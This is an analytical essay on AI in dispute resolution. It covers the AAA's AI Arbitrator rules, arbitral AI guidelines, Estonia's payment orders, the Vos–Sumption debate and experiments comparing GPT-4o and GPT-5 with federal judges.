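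The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines similarly forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate. Their disclosure rule is narrower but more precise. An arbitrator may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. Applied to the Gelderland case, that rule would have required disclosure of the solar panel estimate. CIETAC, China's best-known institution for international arbitration, issued provisional guidelines in July 2025 that also treat AI as an aid and leave the decision to the tribunal.

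All three are soft law, and parties can agree to depart from them. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has offered an AI Arbitrator, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. An AI-drafted award influences the decision, so an arbitrator who used one without the parties' agreement would depart from the London guideline, but under the AAA's rules the parties agree to its use.

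### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, apply to disputes between two parties who submit documents and call no witnesses. A case goes through these stages:

1. **Consent.** The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, an existing AAA arbitration clause sends the case to the ordinary procedure, and the claimant gets the fee back.
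2. **Submissions.** Each side sends its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. The AI system describes each document, and the parties can correct the descriptions.
3. **Appointment.** The AI system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias, and the AAA will then remove that arbitrator.
4. **Feedback.** The system summarises the claims, positions and key issues and builds a timeline. The parties comment on these for the arbitrator.
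5. **Analysis.** The arbitrator edits the list of key issues. The system then analyses each one, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis.
6. **Award.** The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part, and signs it. The award is due five business days after the feedback deadline.

The feedback stage is an improvement on what happens in most courts. The builder would have seen a summary of the file that left out the customer's email, and could have pointed out the omission before any decision. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the summary included the email but the analysis did not address it, only the arbitrator could notice. Judges in California often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing so that the parties can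 challenge it. The AAA could do the same with its drafts, though losing parties would use this to reargue the whole case.

The arbitrator's position is harder to assess. Editing the issues before the system analyses them gives the arbitrator more control than receiving a finished draft would. But the arbitrator is never asked to record a view before reading the system's, a step that the experiments on wrong AI advice support. The rules require diligence and good faith but do not expressly require the arbitrator to read the submissions personally. The money available also limits the arbitrator's time. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the whole $2,500 would pay for about eight hours, and part of it covers the AAA's own costs.

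The rules do not explain how the system picks its own reviewer. A method that favoured arbitrators who finish quickly and change little would defeat the purpose of the review.

The AAA tells prospective users that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but under rule R-2 the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The rule seems the more accurate description. Because the parties agree to both a machine's preliminary decision and a human's review, an arbitrator who signs without reviewing departs from their agreement. A court could reasonably treat that as exceeding the arbitrator's powers, a consequence the AAA may not have intended.

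Proving that an arbitrator relied too heavily on AI would be difficult, partly because parties agree under the AAA's rules not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify about the case. After a Quebec court annulled the award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raised the problem of how to detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious hallucination. The AAA is better placed than most to solve this problem because its platform could log what the arbitrator opened and changed, and the AAA could release the log to a court that asked for it.

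### Use and changes since the launch

The AI Arbitrator had issued no awards as of March, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Procedures that need consent after a dispute has begun commonly have this problem, because a respondent who expects to lose gains nothing from a faster decision.

The advertised savings therefore call for some caution. The AAA credits "early results" with cases that end 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The figures therefore originated as projections from tests rather than a record of decided cases. The timetable also limits how much time AI can save. If the parties use all their time and there is no counterclaim, the deadlines for agreement,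 submissions and the award add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage. AI can shorten only the last week of that.

The AAA has since widened the tool's scope. The tool began with construction disputes, and in May 2026 the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported a limit of $25,000 per claim, which is not in the rules. By December the tool also covered commercial cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July restrict it to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. The parties can also choose a non-binding award. The filing form now requires users to choose, but until the July release it selected a binding award by default, which is an uncomfortable fault in a system that rests on consent.

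The same notes openly list known faults. In some cases, the case highlights page may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement. An arbitrator who trusted that page might dismiss a claim for lack of argument, which is a good practical reason for the arbitrator to open the file. The AAA asks parties who notice the fault to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

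The National Law Review found in May that no court had ruled on whether such an award is enforceable. It is probably enforceable in the United States, because the parties agreed to the procedure and a human signed the result. A court would find it harder to enforce an award from a future version that did not need a human signature.

### Estonia's "robot judge" and payment orders

Courts have automated some small claims for decades, but mostly without the AI judges that people imagine. Estonia's justice ministry said in February 2022 that it had no project to build a "robot judge" and no ambition to start one. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. The ministry was correcting a March 2019 report in Wired that it had asked the government's chief data officer to design such a judge for disputes worth less than €7,000. Commentators still cite Estonia as the country where AI decides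 small claims.

Estonia does have a fast procedure for payment orders, which covers claims of up to €8,000. The creditor files an electronic form, and a single department of Pärnu County Court handles every application in the country. The court sends the debtor a proposal to pay, and the debtor normally has 15 days to object. An objection ends the fast procedure, and the case usually moves to an ordinary court. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that a bailiff can enforce. The procedure has no role for a robot judge because nobody weighs evidence at any stage.

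Germany has a similar procedure and expressly permits machine processing. The order sent to the debtor must state that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. English court staff likewise enter default judgments for fixed sums without a judge considering the merits. So some enforceable orders already do not require a human judge. These systems dispense with the judge only where nobody disputes the claim, and an objection sends the case to a judge.

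A debtor's silence may not mean agreement, because the debtor may have moved house or may not understand the letter. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that national law may not stop a court from checking a consumer contract for unfair terms merely because the consumer failed to object. A person or a program therefore has to read the contract. A language model could probably flag an excessive interest rate quite well, but deciding that the term is unfair is a legal judgment, so the procedure would no longer be purely clerical.

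### Vos and Sumption

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, went further than most senior judges when he suggested in speeches in 2023 that AI might at some stage take some decisions, very minor ones at first. His conditions were that the parties must know which decisions a machine makes and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He doubted that people would ever accept a machine's ruling on the welfare of a child, but thought they might trust one in commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expect. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), he predicted that judges and lawyers will use AI in every aspect of their work, and that justice will become quicker and cheaper.

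Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, disagrees. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026) summarises his June article in The Daily Telegraph. He accepts that AI can help judges work through the documents in a complex fraud case. But he argues that it cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that moral and emotional responses are part of judging. He also expects people to be less willing to accept an adverse decision that seems to come from a machine.

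Vos and Sumption disagree less than it seems, because both make public confidence the test of whether a human must decide. Vos thinks that confidence depends on the kind of case, while Sumption treats judging as personal in every case. Vos is more convincing on routine commercial claims, because few companies that lose a dispute over a delivery date care whether the judge sympathised with them.

His second condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. If most losing parties appeal to a human, the court saves little time, and if hardly any do, the safeguard has little practical effect. A court would also need to know why people did not appeal, because a low rate could mean that they were satisfied or that they could not afford the fee. For now, the English judiciary's position statement rules out all AI decisions.

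### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Posner and Saran tested an AI system as a judge by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had heard a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case. In the case, a general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

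The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Half the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, because it did not require specific direction, and half received one that supported reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. Under the law, the decision should have depended on the precedent but not on the defendant's character.

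The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant than that of the remorseful one, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o was 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. The gap between GPT-4o and the judges was widest when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did. Law students in a follow-up to the original experiment had behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

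None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

The result supports AI judges if a judge's job is only to apply the law, a view lawyers call formalism. By that standard, the model passed where the judges failed. The result counts against AI judges if experience teaches judges to recognize when a rule would produce an injustice, a view closer to legal realism. Students also follow rules closely, but nobody proposes making them judges. Posner and Saran do not choose between these readings, because the choice depends on one's view of a judge's role.

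There are other reasons for caution. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so the appeal had no single correct answer. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in roughly three-quarters of its runs even when the precedent pointed against it, which suggests some bias towards the lower court. It worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the originals were too long for it. Each combination had only about eight judges. Because 25 runs of one model can all share the same mistake, they are not equivalent to 25 judges.

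Posner and Saran also tried to make the model more like a judge. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, and precedent no longer affected them.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Posner and Saran repeated the test on numerous other models and largely confirmed the result. In *Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up, they gave GPT-5 a different problem, about which state's law governed a car accident, that 61 federal judges had faced in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. This is stronger evidence, because the question had a right answer. However, both experiments supplied the facts, so neither tested fact-finding, which takes up most of a contested trial.

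### Which arguments for a human judge survive better models

The argument that human judges are more accurate than AI is weakening faster than the other arguments for keeping them. It is no longer defensible when the task is to apply settled law to agreed facts. Humans are still better at finding disputed facts, but better models will probably narrow that gap too, at least where the evidence is on paper.

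Parties can test their arguments on software before filing them, and this may remain an accuracy problem however good the models become. The AAA now sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on its own submissions. Quinn Emanuel reports that the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. It is meant for planning and settlement, and there is no evidence of abuse. But a well-funded party could in principle run 50 versions of its brief through such a tool and file the one that did best. A human reviewer who reads the file is a partial defence, because the party cannot test drafts on that person.

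Discretion is partly a matter of skill. A judge who sentences a young offender or divides a family's property must weigh factors that no rule ranks, and later models may do this far better than GPT-4o did. But someone also has to decide how lenient the system should be. Colleagues and appeal courts offset the effect of one harsh judge, whereas a supplier or ministry that adjusts a model changes all its sentences at once, which looks more like making law than applying it. A more skilful model would not make its supplier a legitimate lawmaker, though a parliament could set the policy openly.

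The argument from **dignity** is that people who may lose their home or their liberty are entitled to be heard by someone who understands what that means. It concerns how the state treats a person, so it applies even if an AI's decisions are accurate. For anyone who thinks the listener must be capable of being in the same position, it also applies even if the AI writes compassionate reasons. It is a serious reason to keep human judges in criminal and family cases. It has little force when the party is a company, and it is awkward to invoke on behalf of someone who would prefer a quick decision to a sympathetic hearing in two years.

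**Public acceptance** can change, and Chen and colleagues found that it improves when a human has the final say. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The association has a product to sell, and people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the survey does not prove that use creates trust. Still, Sumption's prediction could turn out wrong within a few years. Acceptance is also a weak guide to quality, because the public might come to trust a system with an undetected bias towards repeat claimants, or distrust one that makes fewer mistakes than judges.

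Of the arguments for keeping a human adjudicator, answerability holds up best. A judge can explain a decision, face an appeal and lose the post for misconduct, and none of this applies meaningfully to a model. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) itself relies on this argument: *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* explains that AI does not bring "professional responsibility, or institutional accountability" as a human does. But the AAA's rules weaken the argument, because under them neither the AAA nor the arbitrator can be held liable for anything connected with the case.

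The argument from answerability also proves less than its supporters tend to assume. Answerability requires some person or institution to take responsibility for the decision, correct it and bear the consequences. A state could meet much of that requirement by compensating people for wrongful AI rulings and guaranteeing an appeal to a human judge. The argument establishes that a human must be able to overturn the ruling, but not that a human must make it in the first place.

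### Whether small claims would get a lesser justice

Nearly every proposal for automated judging starts with small claims because the stakes are low for the state, though €8,000 is a great deal of money to most households. If courts automate only small cases, poorer litigants will get software while wealthy ones keep human judges. If that software only reads documents and drafts awards, poorer litigants will also lose the help a human arbitrator can give in reaching a settlement. In Simple Justice's *Will AI Arbitrators Work?* (2025), a lawyer who volunteered as a small-claims arbitrator in Manhattan, and estimates that he heard about 1,500 cases, writes that he was good at getting the parties to settle. A settlement was generally better for them than an award, which the winner still had to collect.

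The usual reply to the equality objection is that it compares AI with a hearing that most poor litigants never get. In the Los Angeles debt cases, hardly any defendants respond, and court staff spend only minutes on each file. An AI system that read every page and noticed when a limitation period had expired would treat those defendants better than the present procedure does. The reply is largely right, and those who raise the objection need to explain how else they would improve the handling of those cases.

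But it supports some kinds of automation much more than others. Software that checks a creditor's papers for defects helps absent defendants, while software that makes it cheaper for a creditor to obtain judgment encourages more claims, including bad ones, against people who will not respond. A court could adopt only the first kind by letting AI reject or query a claim but requiring a person to approve any order against a defendant who has not appeared.

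Starting with business disputes would also avoid much of the objection. Companies can judge the risk, hire lawyers and refuse consent, and they have the weakest claim to a sympathetic human listener. The AAA has mostly done this, with construction and commercial cases, though its intake form now includes a question about whether either party is a homeowner. A homeowner in a dispute with a contractor may understand the choice much less well than the contractor. The homeowner's consent would be more meaningful if a human arbitrator were available for the same $2,500, but then the AAA would have to pay for the extra hours.
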